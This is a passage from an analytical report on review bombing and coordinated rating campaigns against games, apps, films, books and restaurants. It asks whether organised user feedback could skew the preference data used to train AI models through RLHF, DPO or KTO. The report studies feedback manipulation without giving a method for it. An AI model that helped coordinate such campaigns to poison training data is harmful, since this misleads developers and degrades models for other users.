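# Review Bombing and Coordinated Rating Campaigns as Precedents for Organized AI Feedback

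## What review bombs are, and where AI systems collect ratings

A review bomb is a large, sudden, organized wave of ratings meant to move a product's public score or force its maker to respond. Most are negative. The term goes back to at least 2008, when it described a protest by buyers of a computer game, and the practice has since spread to apps, films, books and restaurants. AI companies now also collect ratings from the public and train their models on some of them. Users could in principle organize that feedback too, and past review bombs are the obvious place to look for what would happen.

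In April 2019, players posted negative reviews of *Borderlands 2*, a shooting game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. They objected that its sequel was about to go on sale only at the rival Epic Games Store. Valve, which runs Steam, marked the reviews from 3 to 15 April as off-topic, according to *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026), a master's dissertation that draws on more than 103 million Steam reviews. One review that Ribeiro quotes is entirely about Epic's business deals.

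People who study or police review bombing disagree about what counts. Valve's 2019 definition, which GameRevolution reported at the time, was many reviews posted in a short period with the aim of lowering a game's score. The company's current advice to developers, Steamworks' *User Reviews*, describes players who use reviews "to voice their unhappiness, lower a review score and provoke a response". Neither wording requires players to coordinate. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) does, defining a review bomb as a quick surge that a group coordinates to manipulate public opinion. Ribeiro also requires coordination, counts only negative waves, and expects the motive to go beyond the experience of playing the game.

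The number of review bombs depends on how the term is defined. Ribeiro started with 118 games that Valve had flagged and kept 89. Ribeiro excluded 16 because their reviews were mostly positive and seemed meant to boost the game, and seven because their reviews showed no consistent grievance originating outside the game. The other six had too few reviews or implausibly long flagged periods. A broad definition is more useful for AI feedback because organized praise can mislead a company as badly as organized complaints.

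### Real people, real use, joint action

Three questions help to tell a review bomb from the things people confuse it with.

| | Are the raters real, separate people? | Did they use the product? | Did they act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review bomb | Usually | Some or all of them | Yes |
| Fake review | Sometimes | No, or not as described | Not necessarily |
| Sock puppets | No, one person runs several accounts | Perhaps that one person did | No, there is nobody to act with |
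| Ordinary mass dissatisfaction | Yes | Yes | No |

A fake review comes from someone who did not have the experience it describes. In *Fake reviews* (2025), its guidance on a new British law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that a trader's dislike of a review does not make it fake. The reviewer need not have paid. Someone who reviews a gift, or a hotel stay they cut short because they felt unsafe, is still a genuine reviewer. The American rule, in force since October 2024, treats the first two questions in the table separately. Its text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, forbids a business to write or sell a review that falsely claims that the reviewer exists, and lists separately the false claim that the reviewer used the product.

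Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) add that the rule covers false accounts of what happened to the reviewer, not insincere opinions. Ordinary consumers cannot be liable under it for what they write. So an American player who owns a game, enjoys it and pans it to punish the publisher does not break the rule. It is less clear whether such a review would count as truthful under the British wording, which requires reviews to reflect genuine experience, but the British ban is also aimed at commercial conduct.

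Sock puppets are accounts that one person secretly runs while posing as several. They can make one angry customer or a marketing department look like a crowd. Businesses use them more often to praise themselves than to attack rivals, according to Cantone and colleagues. Review bombers can use them too, so a real campaign may include some fake participants.

Ordinary dissatisfaction is harder to separate out. Valve flagged a wave of negative reviews of the game *Tools Up!*, but Ribeiro read them, found that most were about the game itself, for example its lack of a multiplayer mode, and removed the game from the list. That decision was sensible, but the subject of a review is only a rough substitute for evidence that people acted together. That evidence usually lies outside the store, on Reddit, 4chan or Discord, where somebody settles on a grievance and calls on others to act before the ratings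 arrive. Thousands of people who read the same announcement in the morning can post the same complaint by the afternoon without an organizer, and a forum can also organize a campaign about a bug.

*Helldivers 2* is a harder case because its campaign came from customers who objected to a condition of playing the game. In 2024 Sony, the game's publisher, announced that players would have to link the game to an account on PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. Ribeiro reports that players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews within days. Sony then reversed the policy. Steam accepts reviews only from people who have played the game and, according to Steamworks, counts a review toward the score only if the account also bought the game on Steam.

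Such raters are often more committed to a game than the average reviewer. In the waves Ribeiro studied, reviewers had played for a median of about 125 hours, compared with about 100 for reviewers at other times. A filter designed to catch bots and people unfamiliar with the game would let most of them through.

Metacritic, which collects reviews of games and films, lets anyone with an account rate a game, so it is much harder there to know who has played it. After *The Last of Us Part II* was released in June 2020, the site received about 65,000 reviews of it in six weeks, many from people who objected to the game's female leads and LGBTQ characters. Cantone and colleagues searched the 51,120 English reviews for signs of fakery, such as copied text and usernames made only of numbers, and found them in 1,722, less than 4%. The true share may be higher, since Metacritic may already have deleted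 some fakes and the search would have missed well-made ones.

About 79% of the accounts had reviewed nothing else, but this was equally true of the game's defenders and its attackers. Many of the defenders came later and posted high ratings to cancel the first wave, a practice called counter-bombing. Some admitted in their reviews that the game did not deserve the 10 out of 10 they were giving it.

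### How ratings become a score

Those tens made sense because Metacritic's User Score is a plain average of ratings from 0 to 10. An extreme rating moves the average more than a moderate one, so a person who thinks a game is worth a 7 but wants to raise its score has a reason to give it a 10. About 70% of the English-language ratings of *The Last of Us Part II* were 0, 1 or 10. The score settled at 5.7, while a normal score on the site is about 7.

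Steam reviewers can only say whether they recommend a game, and the game's score is the percentage who do. A furious player's review lowers the score as much as a mildly disappointed player's, so a campaign can increase its effect only by recruiting more people. Steam shows one score for the last 30 days and another for the game's whole life, and a short wave of reviews usually affects the 30-day score far more. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) notes that since March 2019, Steam's owner, Valve, has also excluded from the score any reviews posted during what it judges to be off-topic review bombs.

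Most shoppers see a label before a percentage. Ribeiro lists the minimum percentage of positive reviews for each label as 95% for "Overwhelmingly Positive", 80% for "Very Positive", 70% for "Mostly Positive", 40% for "Mixed" and 20% for "Mostly Negative", though Valve also applies undisclosed factors. On the percentages alone, a game with 820 positive reviews out of 1,000 would lose its "Very Positive" label after 26 more negative ones, while a game that fell from 94% to 81% would keep the same label.

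The Steam rating of *Slay the Spire 2*, one of the best-selling games of 2026, fell from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Mixed" after updates that some players disliked, and then to "Mostly Negative" after a review bomb, according to *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026). Ordinary dissatisfaction had caused much of the decline before the campaign began. The final drop also carries a penalty, because Steam is less likely to feature a game when under 40% of its reviews are positive.

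### Where people rate AI systems

App stores are the most familiar of the three places. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have phone apps. Anyone who has installed one can rate it from one to five stars, and the store publishes an average. The rating covers the whole product, and people can easily use it to judge the company behind it, much as they do on Steam.

On the best-known public leaderboard, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. The site uses these votes to rank the models. Someone who wants to lower a particular model's ranking must first work out which answer came from it.

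The third place is inside the product, where ordinary users rate an AI system's answers as they work with it. User feedback here means these ratings. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI collected them from ChatGPT users in May 2023. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment, or ask for a second answer and mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a thumbs-down brought up a list of ready-made complaints, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers and asked the user to choose.

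In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had given feedback, 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had written comments. They recruited partly through online AI forums and partly through a paid survey panel, so the figures do not describe users in general. In the design they studied, users cannot see anyone else's feedback or change their own after sending it. OpenAI also does not publish each vote as a store publishes a review. FTC staff define a consumer review as an evaluation that a site or platform publishes, so a thumbs-down that only OpenAI receives seems to fall outside the FTC's rule on consumer reviews.

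### How a rating can train a model

Preference data are records of which answers people liked better. A typical record contains a question, two answers and a label showing which answer the person preferred. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives less information because it rates only one answer. Developers can train a model on such records.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like an answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users this way, along with other labelled comparisons, to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts than its predecessor.

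A reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. The usual training formula links two such numbers to the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's number is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as well as possible. Leaderboards often use the same formula, with one number for each model instead of one for each answer.

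Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its earlier version. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without converting them into pairs. It weighs the answers by a formula adapted from psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on how people value gains and losses.

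With all three methods, a rating can affect more than what was rated. A negative review of *Borderlands 2* lowers that game's score, but a thumbs-down used in training can change how a model answers questions the rater never asked. Thousands of other ratings may also outweigh it.

### What must be alike

Past review bombs can help predict AI feedback only if the two are alike in the ways that made review bombs possible and sometimes effective. The three most important conditions are why people rate, what the organizers can see, and what the company does with the ratings.

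Early evidence suggests that protest is not the main motive for sending feedback to AI companies. Among the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, the leading motive was to contribute to AI development, and social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed reasons. But these were mostly early adopters in the spring of 2023, and the survey did not ask about a dispute with the company. Review bombers, too, are mostly ordinary raters until a dispute arises, and Ribeiro found that they still recommend more games than they pan. How people use a feedback button when there is no dispute may therefore not predict much about how they would use it during one.

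Organizers also need to see whether their campaign is working. On Steam they can watch the score fall and the label change, and players have bargaining power because they can revise their reviews if the company gives in. App stores publish average ratings, and leaderboards publish ranks. ChatGPT shows no running total of its thumbs ratings, and only 11% of the comment writers in the survey had heard back from OpenAI. The lack of a meeting place inside ChatGPT is probably a smaller obstacle, since game campaigns form on outside forums anyway. About a fifth of the respondents already shared feedback about ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on Twitter (now X).

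The largest difference may be how the ratings are used. Buyers read store scores, and a review bomb puts pressure on a company largely because other people can see it. User feedback on an AI system goes to the developer, which may train on it, filter it or not use it. A campaign could therefore fail without its organizers knowing why, or change a model's behaviour without the public noticing the campaign.

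## Rating campaigns against games, apps, films, books and restaurants, 2008 to 2026

Stores and review sites publish their scores, so reporters could follow the older campaigns as they happened and record how far a score fell and what the company did next. Some campaigns demanded something the target could grant, such as dropping a rule. Others punished the target for what it was, or for something it could no longer undo. The two kinds need separate treatment because only campaigns with a demand can win a concession.

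### Games, 2008 to 2024

The first well-known review bomb hit *Spore*, a game Electronic Arts (EA) released in September 2008. EA had added digital rights management (DRM) software to prevent piracy. Buyers had to activate the game online and could do so only three times. After that, according to a review quoted in Consumerist's *Backlash* (2008), they would have to call EA and prove they had bought the game.

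On 7 September, Benenson (2008), in *Spore losing the DRM Fight*, counted 14 one-star reviews of *Spore* on Amazon, then 144 in an update to the same post. Two days later Consumerist counted 1,494, when the game was also Amazon's top seller. The Escapist reported that *Spore* had almost 3,000 reviews and an average of 1.5 stars by the time EA made concessions.

Benenson wondered whether anyone was organizing the one-star Amazon reviews of *Spore*, but he searched for a campaign by Defective by Design, a group that opposes DRM, and found none. The blogs Boing Boing and Kotaku then linked to his post, and at least one later writer credited it with setting off the wave of reviews. One commenter on the post had gone to Amazon to read about the game, learned of the DRM from the reviews, and added another one-star review. Rating campaigns usually start on outside forums, but *Spore* looks like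 a partial exception, and it is doubtful that its earliest reviewers were organized.

On 19 September, EA apologized and raised the limit from three computers to five, according to Milian's *Spore SecuROM copy protection system draws lawsuit* (2008). The Register (2008) described the new rule as unlimited installations on up to five computers at a time. Players therefore needed a way to take old computers off the list, but EA released a tool for this only later, according to ABC News' *EA Delivers Spore De-Authorization Tool, Keeps Activation Limit* (2008). EA would not remove the DRM, but it promised to switch it off if the company ever stopped supporting the game. *EA could help end DRM* (2008) called this promise unenforceable. Three days after the apology, a customer sued EA over the DRM. By then, *Spore* had sold a million copies.

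Over the next decade Steam became the main place for such protests. In 2015 Valve and Bethesda, the publisher of *Skyrim*, began letting people sell mods (player-made additions to a game). Players responded with negative reviews, and the companies soon cancelled the scheme and refunded buyers, according to PCGamesN. Two years later Bethesda brought back paid mods as "Creation Club", and players again posted negative reviews.

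Players review-bombed *Grand Theft Auto V* in June 2017. Take-Two, the parent company of the game's developer, Rockstar, had ordered the makers of the modding tool OpenIV to stop. More than 81,000 people signed a petition, and the game's recent reviews fell to "Mostly Negative". Rockstar then reached an agreement with Take-Two to leave single-player mods alone. PCGamesN could not tell whether the reviews had caused this. Four months after the dispute began, the game was still labeled "Mixed", although by then many reviewers were complaining about its cheat detection.

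Chinese players were meanwhile using Steam reviews to ask for translations. *Football Manager* fans had wanted one for years. According to PC Invasion, Miles Jacobson, who runs the studio behind the game, tweeted in 2011 that a Chinese version would need 20,000 of the people pirating the game to buy it, and that this would not happen. When *Football Manager 2017* appeared on Steam without Chinese, fans accused him of breaking a promise. PCGamesN reported that only 30% of the game's roughly 1,000 reviews were positive before its official release in November 2016. The publisher had offered to let players translate the game themselves. A few months later the studio added Simplified Chinese, according to PC Invasion.

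*Nier: Automata* met the same protest in 2017 and received 1,113 negative reviews in a single day, according to the South China Morning Post. More than a year later it still had no Simplified Chinese, Game Developer noted. The two campaigns made the same demand on the same store within about six months of each other, but only *Football Manager* got the translation. The number of negative reviews does not seem to explain the difference. *Football Manager* is an annual series whose Chinese fans had been asking for years, and Jacobson was already arguing with them in public, so its studio may have had more to gain from a translation.

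Other protests by Chinese players were larger or angrier. *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* drew an average of 5,400 negative reviews a day over in-game advertisements and slow servers. In 2019 players of the Taiwanese horror game *Devotion* found an insult to Xi Jinping hidden in an image. Positive reviews fell from 90% of about 4,000 to 40%. The studio removed the image at once, but within days the game was gone from Steam. Ratings were hardly the only pressure on the studio, since the insult also put its whole business in China at risk.

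The best-known success is the protest against Sony's requirement that *Helldivers 2* players have PlayStation Network accounts. Sony announced the rule on a Friday in May 2024. By Saturday the game's overall Steam rating had dropped from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Mixed", and late on Sunday Sony cancelled the plan, according to PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest*.

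Sony faced other pressures that weekend besides the reviews. PlayStation Network does not operate in 177 of the countries and territories where Steam had sold *Helldivers 2*, so owners there stood to lose access to the game. It disappeared from sale there, and Valve began giving refunds regardless of playtime. Arrowhead, the studio that made the game, sided fairly openly with its customers, and its head afterwards praised their "willpower". It is therefore hard to say how much the review score influenced Sony. PC Gamer points out that the reviewers did not think *Helldivers 2* was a bad game, and that it remained the best-selling game of the year so far.

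### Games in 2026

In the most prominent cases of 2026, it is less clear who was acting and why. *Highguard*, a free shooting game, launched in January with nearly 100,000 simultaneous players on Steam and had fewer than 5,000 within a month. Josh Sobel, an artist the studio had laid off, partly blamed online creators who had mocked the game since its first trailer. He said it had received more than 14,000 "review bombs" from people who had played for less than an hour, many without finishing the tutorial. Dark Horizons' *Review Bombing Impacted “Highguard,” “Starsand”* reports his account.

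Sobel's evidence is weak because a person who tries a free game, dislikes it and leaves after 40 minutes looks the same in the data as one who came only to post a bad review. The steep fall in the number of players suggests that many of the reviewers meant what they wrote. Hostile videos may still have sent people to the game expecting to hate it, though Sobel did not claim that the videos were the sole cause of its failure.

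That February, the makers of *Starsand Island*, a Chinese farming game, complained of a flood of glowing reviews, posted at nearly the same time after very little play. Some of the accounts had requested refunds right after posting. The studio suspected that the praise was an attack, presumably meant to make it look as if the studio had bought the reviews, and asked whoever was responsible to stop. Nobody has established who that was. If one person or firm ran the accounts, the reviews came from sock puppets rather than a crowd of separate players.

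In November 2026, *Grand Theft Auto VI* drew the year's largest wave of review bombing on Metacritic. Critics gave the game an average of 99 out of 100. Shepard (2026) reported in *Grand Theft Auto 6 Is Not Immune To The Anti-Woke Crusade* that the review bombing began on 20 November, the day after release. According to Igromania's *GTA 6 могла стать жертвой ревью-бомбинга на Metacritic* (2026), Metacritic had already deleted fake reviews posted before anyone could buy the game, and the user score was 5.4 out of 10 after almost 32,000 reviews.

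The score then barely moved. KonsoliFIN's *GTAVI sai arvostelupommituksen* (2026) gives it as 5.6 after more than 54,000 reviews, 44% of them negative. Some reviewers were angry about politics, and some admitted that they had not played the game. Others complained about bugs and the limit of 30 frames per second on consoles, so some of the negative reviews reflected ordinary dissatisfaction. The reviews did not hurt the launch much. The game took $3.79 billion on its first day, according to GAMINGbible's *GTA 6 fans list every 'legitimate' complaint as GOTY gets reviewbombed* (2026).

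VGC's *As GTA 6 gets review-bombed on Metacritic, GTA fans have started review-bombing* (2026) reported that some of the game's defenders, besides posting tens, rated down the new version of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, then the year's top-rated game among Metacritic users. Its score fell from 9.6 to 8.3. In February, admirers of *Breaking Bad* had similarly rated down an episode of *A Knight of the Seven Kingdoms* to stop it from matching the perfect 10 that one *Breaking Bad* episode held on IMDb, the film and television database. Fans of *A Knight of the Seven Kingdoms* retaliated, and the *Breaking Bad* episode fell to 9.5. In both cases, the raters wanted to protect a favourite's place in a ranking, which lowering a rival's score does as well as raising the favourite's. They had no quarrel with the makers of what they rated.

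### Apps

In May 2020 the Indian YouTuber CarryMinati published a video mocking a TikTok creator, and YouTube took it down. His fans and right-wing activists then posted one-star reviews of TikTok in the Google Play store, many from fake accounts. Between 16 and 21 May the app's rating fell from 4.5 stars to 1.2. Google deleted more than five million one-star reviews as spam, and the rating recovered.

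At the end of June the Indian government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. People who had posted one-star reviews under the slogan "Ban TikTok" had wanted this outcome, but there is little reason to credit their reviews. The ban followed a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers, and the government cited national security. TikTok also could not have resolved the fans' original grievance, because YouTube had removed the video.

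In February 2020, Chinese schools that had closed because of COVID-19 were teaching through DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app. Pupils heard a false rumour that Apple would remove any app whose rating fell low enough, and within days they lowered DingTalk's rating from 4.9 stars to 1.4. DingTalk's staff responded with jokes and a video in which they begged the children for mercy, and lessons continued. American pupils tried the same thing on Google Classroom in April, and many of them also wrongly believed that a low rating would get the app removed.

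Robinhood, an American share-trading app, is the hardest app case to judge. On 28 January 2021 it stopped customers from buying shares in GameStop and several other companies after members of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets had helped drive up the share prices. More than 100,000 negative reviews lowered its Google Play rating from about four stars to one, and Google deleted many of them. Customers clearly wanted to buy the shares again, and Robinhood allowed limited purchases the next day and lifted the last limits in early February.

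Robinhood said that the clearing house that settles its trades had demanded a far larger deposit, and that it could lift the limits once it had raised more money. It raised over $3 billion within days. It was also facing lawsuits and angry members of Congress. On this evidence, it would probably have lifted the limits at about the same time even if nobody had rated the app.

### Films and books

Campaigns against films have more often been about who made them or who appears in them. *Captain Marvel* became a target before its release in March 2019, after its star, Brie Larson, called for more diversity among the journalists who interviewed her. Before the film opened, users of the review site Rotten Tomatoes said they did not want to see it. Within hours of its opening, it had more than 50,000 audience reviews on the site, most negative. Rotten Tomatoes changed its rules. The film earned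 more than $1.1 billion worldwide.

The IMDb score of Disney's *Snow White* (2025) sank to 1.5 out of 10 on about 284,000 votes, and the site attached a warning about unusual voting. Many of the voters disliked what its lead actress, Rachel Zegler, had said about the 1937 original, and others objected to her or her co-star Gal Gadot over the war in Gaza. The film earned roughly $205 million, less than it reportedly cost to make. But critics were also lukewarm, and the political quarrel had been putting people off for months before anyone could vote. The low score may have reflected the film's unpopularity more than it caused it.

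Authors are more vulnerable to rating campaigns than studios, because one person may have to decide alone and quickly how to respond. In June 2023 the American novelist Elizabeth Gilbert announced *The Snow Forest*, a novel about a Russian family in twentieth-century Siberia. Ukrainian readers objected to a book set in Russia while Russia was at war with their country. More than 500 people gave it one star on Goodreads, a site for rating books, eight months before its planned publication. Gilbert withdrew the novel six days after announcing it.

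No member of the public had read any of the novel, and the wave of ratings was tiny compared with the one against *Helldivers 2*. But Gilbert said she was responding to an outpouring of messages from Ukrainian readers, which reached her both directly and through Goodreads. The ratings probably mattered more as further evidence of how many people were hurt than for their effect on the book's score.

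Later in 2023, other writers discovered that Cait Corrain, a fantasy author whose first novel was forthcoming, had been using several sock puppet accounts on Goodreads to give low ratings to other authors' books. One person was behind these ratings, which only resembled a coordinated campaign. Corrain's publisher dropped the novel.

### Restaurants

In June 2018 the owner of the Red Hen, a small restaurant in Lexington, Virginia, asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, then President Trump's press secretary, to leave. Sanders described this on Twitter the next morning. Thousands of people who had never eaten there then rated the restaurant on the review site Yelp. Trump's supporters gave it one star, and his opponents responded with five. Yelp flagged the page and removed reviews that did not describe a visit. The restaurant closed for almost two weeks, mainly because of protests outside. Some people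 also directed their anger at unrelated restaurants called the Red Hen in other towns.

On 9 December 2024, an employee at a McDonald's in Altoona, Pennsylvania, called the police, who arrested Luigi Mangione there on suspicion of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. People who sympathized with Mangione posted one-star reviews of the restaurant complaining of "rats" in the kitchen, meaning informers. Google deleted reviews, and Yelp temporarily stopped accepting new ones. The restaurant could do nothing to satisfy the reviewers, because the arrest had already happened.

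### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Where people gathered | Size | What followed | A demand the target could grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spore*, Amazon, 2008 | Limit of three activations | Amazon and blogs; no organizer found | Almost 3,000 reviews, average 1.5 stars | EA raised the limit to five but kept the DRM | Yes |
| *Football Manager 2017*, Steam, 2016 | No Chinese version | No organizer reported | 30% positive of about 1,000 | Studio added Chinese months later | Yes |
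| *Nier: Automata*, Steam, 2017 | No Chinese version | No organizer reported | 1,113 negative reviews in a day | Still no Chinese a year later | Yes |
| *Captain Marvel*, Rotten Tomatoes, 2019 | Star's remarks on diversity | Social media | Over 50,000 reviews in hours | Site changed its rules; film made over $1.1 billion | No |
| DingTalk, App Store, 2020 | Online lessons | Rumour among pupils | 4.9 to 1.4 stars | Staff begged for mercy; lessons continued | No, schools set the lessons |
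| TikTok, Google Play, 2020 | YouTube removed a video | A YouTuber's fans | 4.5 to 1.2 stars | Google deleted over five million reviews | No |
| Robinhood, Google Play, 2021 | Ban on buying certain shares | Reddit | Over 100,000 reviews | Company lifted the ban after raising money | Yes |
| *The Snow Forest*, Goodreads, 2023 | Russian setting | Goodreads and messages to the author | Over 500 one-star ratings | Author withdrew the book | Arguably |
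| *Helldivers 2*, Steam, 2024 | Compulsory account | Reddit and Discord | Over 200,000 reviews | Sony dropped the rule in two days | Yes |
| Red Hen, Yelp, 2018 | Owner turned a politician away | Twitter | Thousands of reviews | Closed for almost two weeks, then reopened | No |
| McDonald's in Altoona, 2024 | Employee called the police | Social media | No reliable count | Google deleted reviews | No |
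| *Snow White*, IMDb, 2025 | Actors' opinions | No single organizer known | About 284,000 votes | Site posted a warning; film lost money | No |
| *Highguard*, Steam, 2026 | Mocked trailer | Creators' videos, by one account | Over 14,000 reviews, by the same account | Most players left | None known |
| *Starsand Island*, Steam, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A "flood" of praise | Studio asked it to stop | None known |
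| *Grand Theft Auto VI*, Metacritic, 2026 | Politics, bugs, frame rate | No single organizer known | 44% negative of over 54,000 | Record sales | For some reviewers |

The third column has the least evidence behind it. Reporters could see the number of reviews on a page, but few traced who first asked others to post. In several cases, the evidence of organization is little more than how quickly the reviews appeared and how similar the complaints were. Ribeiro argues that organized online communities drive all the famous cases, which is plausible for *Helldivers 2* and Robinhood but not established for every row.

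### Did campaigns with a demand win more often?

At first sight, most campaigns that made a demand the target could grant succeeded. The table includes six such campaigns, if *The Snow Forest* counts, and those against *Skyrim*, *Grand Theft Auto V* and *Dota 2* bring the total to nine. Valve's customers review-bombed *Dota 2* in 2017 because they wanted a new *Half-Life* game. Six of the nine campaigns got what they asked for, the one against *Spore* got part of it, and those against *Nier: Automata* and *Dota 2* got nothing.

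The six cases look less impressive when examined individually. Robinhood had a financial reason to lift its ban. The *Football Manager* translation took months, and PCGamesN left open why Rockstar changed its mind. *Skyrim*'s publisher reversed its concession after two years. Gilbert's critics could be described either as making a demand or as punishing a book for its subject. *Helldivers 2* is the strongest case because the company reversed its decision within two days and said it was responding to feedback. However, refunds and lost sales could also explain that reversal.

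Counting concessions also biases the result against campaigns that made no demands. The people who gave *Captain Marvel* one star had asked for nothing that Disney could do, so they could not win by this measure. They might still have succeeded by ruining the target, but campaigns meant to punish did badly at that too. *Captain Marvel* and *Grand Theft Auto VI* sold enormously, TikTok's rating recovered, and the Red Hen reopened. Two smaller games that fans of YouTubers attacked also survived. *Firewatch*, whose makers had a YouTuber's videos taken down after he used a racist slur, kept its "Very Positive" overall rating, though its recent reviews fell to "Mixed". *Titan Souls*, one of whose artists had mocked another YouTuber, lost little, and its attackers later removed most of their reviews. *Devotion* is the clearest exception, and in that case Chinese political pressure reinforced the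 reviews.

How much a company would lose by conceding may predict the outcome better than the number of angry reviewers. Sony only had to cancel a rule that had not yet taken effect. EA allowed two extra activations, at little cost, but kept the DRM, which it believed protected its sales. Translation costs a substantial amount, and one studio paid for it while another did not. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and such patterns are easy to find in hindsight.

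A rating campaign may succeed without lowering the score. In September 2026 Turkish players review-bombed *Hearts of Iron IV*, a war game, after its publisher, Paradox, banned a user from its Discord server for using a portrait of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, as a profile picture. Valve marked the reviews as off-topic, which normally keeps them out of the score, but Paradox still revised its rules on historical profile pictures. The players had also called for a boycott, and news coverage did not depend on whether the reviews counted toward the score.

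Ratings do not always recover after a dispute ends. After Sony's reversal, *Helldivers 2* players urged one another to delete or change their negative reviews. Nobody seems to have managed anything similar for *Grand Theft Auto V*. A company that gives in therefore cannot count on regaining its old score, which weakens both its own bargaining position and that of the reviewers.

### Why the famous cases mislead

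These cases are a biased sample, because campaigns become famous when they are very large, have a famous target, or succeed. Reporters have little reason to write about 300 people who demanded a translation, lowered a score by two points for a week and gave up. Failed campaigns mostly go unreported, so a success rate based on press coverage will be too high, perhaps by a great deal.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose players start 1,000 campaigns with a clear demand and 50 succeed, a rate of 5%. If the press covers 30 of the successes and only 19 of the 950 failures, a reader who collects the news stories will find 49 campaigns and a success rate of 61%. The tally above, six wins out of nine, is about what such a reader would find even if campaigns almost always failed.

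The bias also affects participants. According to PC Gamer, PC players have learned from years of visible successes to turn to reviews first whenever they object to something, and the magazine expected *Helldivers 2* to encourage the habit. Players remember Sony's retreat, but very few outside China would have heard that the campaign against *Nier: Automata* got no response.

A better sample would start from ratings rather than news coverage. Ribeiro comes closest, having searched 83,420 games with at least one review for Valve's off-topic label, a method that picks up obscure games as easily as famous ones. But Valve applies the label only to waves of reviews that it has noticed and judged irrelevant to buyers, so a protest about a game's own faults may never receive it. The label also gives only the dates of a wave, not what the reviewers wanted or whether they got it. To calculate a success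 rate, someone would have to find out how the dispute over each labeled game ended.

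## How platforms detect and discount rating campaigns

Valve's off-topic label is one of several tools platforms use to keep organized ratings from distorting a score. Platforms also restrict who may rate and when, temporarily stop accepting ratings, delete them, give some less weight, or split one score into several. Every method affects some people who had no part in a campaign. A platform can see that 5,400 ratings arrived in a week when it expected 400, but it often cannot tell which 400 would have come anyway. Researchers have measured how well software detects such waves, but platforms publish little about their own error rates.

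### Proof of purchase

Steam counts only buyers' reviews toward a game's score. People who borrowed the game from a relative's library or tried it during a free weekend can post reviews, but these don't affect the score. In September 2016 Valve also stopped counting reviews from people who had activated a game with a key, a code that developers can give away or sell elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Valve slightly tweaks Steam's review system again* reported that this annoyed developers who had sent keys to their Kickstarter backers, because the score now left out some of their keenest fans. Valve responded by showing those reviews by default, but according to Steamworks it still does not count them.

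Rotten Tomatoes bases its default audience score, the percentage of raters who liked a film, on "Verified Ratings" whenever it can confirm ticket purchases. A rating is verified if the person bought a ticket on Fandango, an online ticket seller, according to a Rotten Tomatoes announcement. For other titles, the site shows a score based on all ratings, which readers can also choose to see for films with a verified score. A rating from a viewer who bought a ticket elsewhere may therefore not count toward the score most people see.

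Sony's store is stricter. It accepts ratings only from accounts that acquired the game through PlayStation, and each account can review a product only once.

These conditions make a campaign by outsiders expensive. To lower the Steam score of a $60 game, 5,000 people who do not own it would have to spend $300,000 in total, although some could ask for refunds, as several of the accounts that praised *Starsand Island* did. A free game such as *Highguard* lacks this barrier. People who already own a game also pay nothing extra to review it negatively. That may be why players who objected to *Borderlands 3* going to a rival store posted negative reviews of *Borderlands 2*, which many of them had already bought on Steam.

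### Waiting periods

Metacritic does not check whether users have bought a game, but since July 2020 it has made them wait after a game's official release before rating it. Metacritic gives the wait as 36 hours, though some sources give 48. Users can rate films, television shows and albums from the day of release.

The 48-hour figure may come from early news reports. Press Start (2020) estimated the wait at 24 to 48 hours, but also quoted the notice on the page for *Ghost of Tsushima*, where Metacritic told users to come back at noon Pacific time on 18 July. The game had come out on 17 July, so the wait was 36 hours from midnight that day. Game Developer also reported 36 hours that month. Metacritic said it wanted people to have time to play before they reviewed. It denied reacting to any single game, though the change came weeks after the review bombing of *The Last of Us Part II*.

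A delay is useful because the first ratings of a controversial game tend to be the most extreme. According to Press Start, the user score of *The Last of Us Part II* rose from about 3 at launch to 5.5 a month later. But a delay only postpones a campaign whose members are willing to wait. The review bombing of *Grand Theft Auto VI* began the day after release, which is when Metacritic would have started to accept ratings. The site reportedly had to delete fake reviews before then, which suggests that some reviews got past the block.

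Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, instead holds each new rating and review for about 24 hours before publishing it or counting it in the app's score, regardless of the app's age. Google introduced the delay in September 2022, according to Lokmat Times (2022). If its systems detect suspicious activity during that time, Google holds all new ratings of the app while it investigates, then publishes the ones it considers honest and removes the rest. Developers can read and answer the held reviews in the meantime, according to Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*.

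This probably also makes a campaign harder to sustain. The pupils who attacked DingTalk in 2020 could watch its rating fall, which must have encouraged others to join. Under the current rule, the first participants on Google Play would see no effect for at least a day, and perhaps never.

### Excluding a marked period

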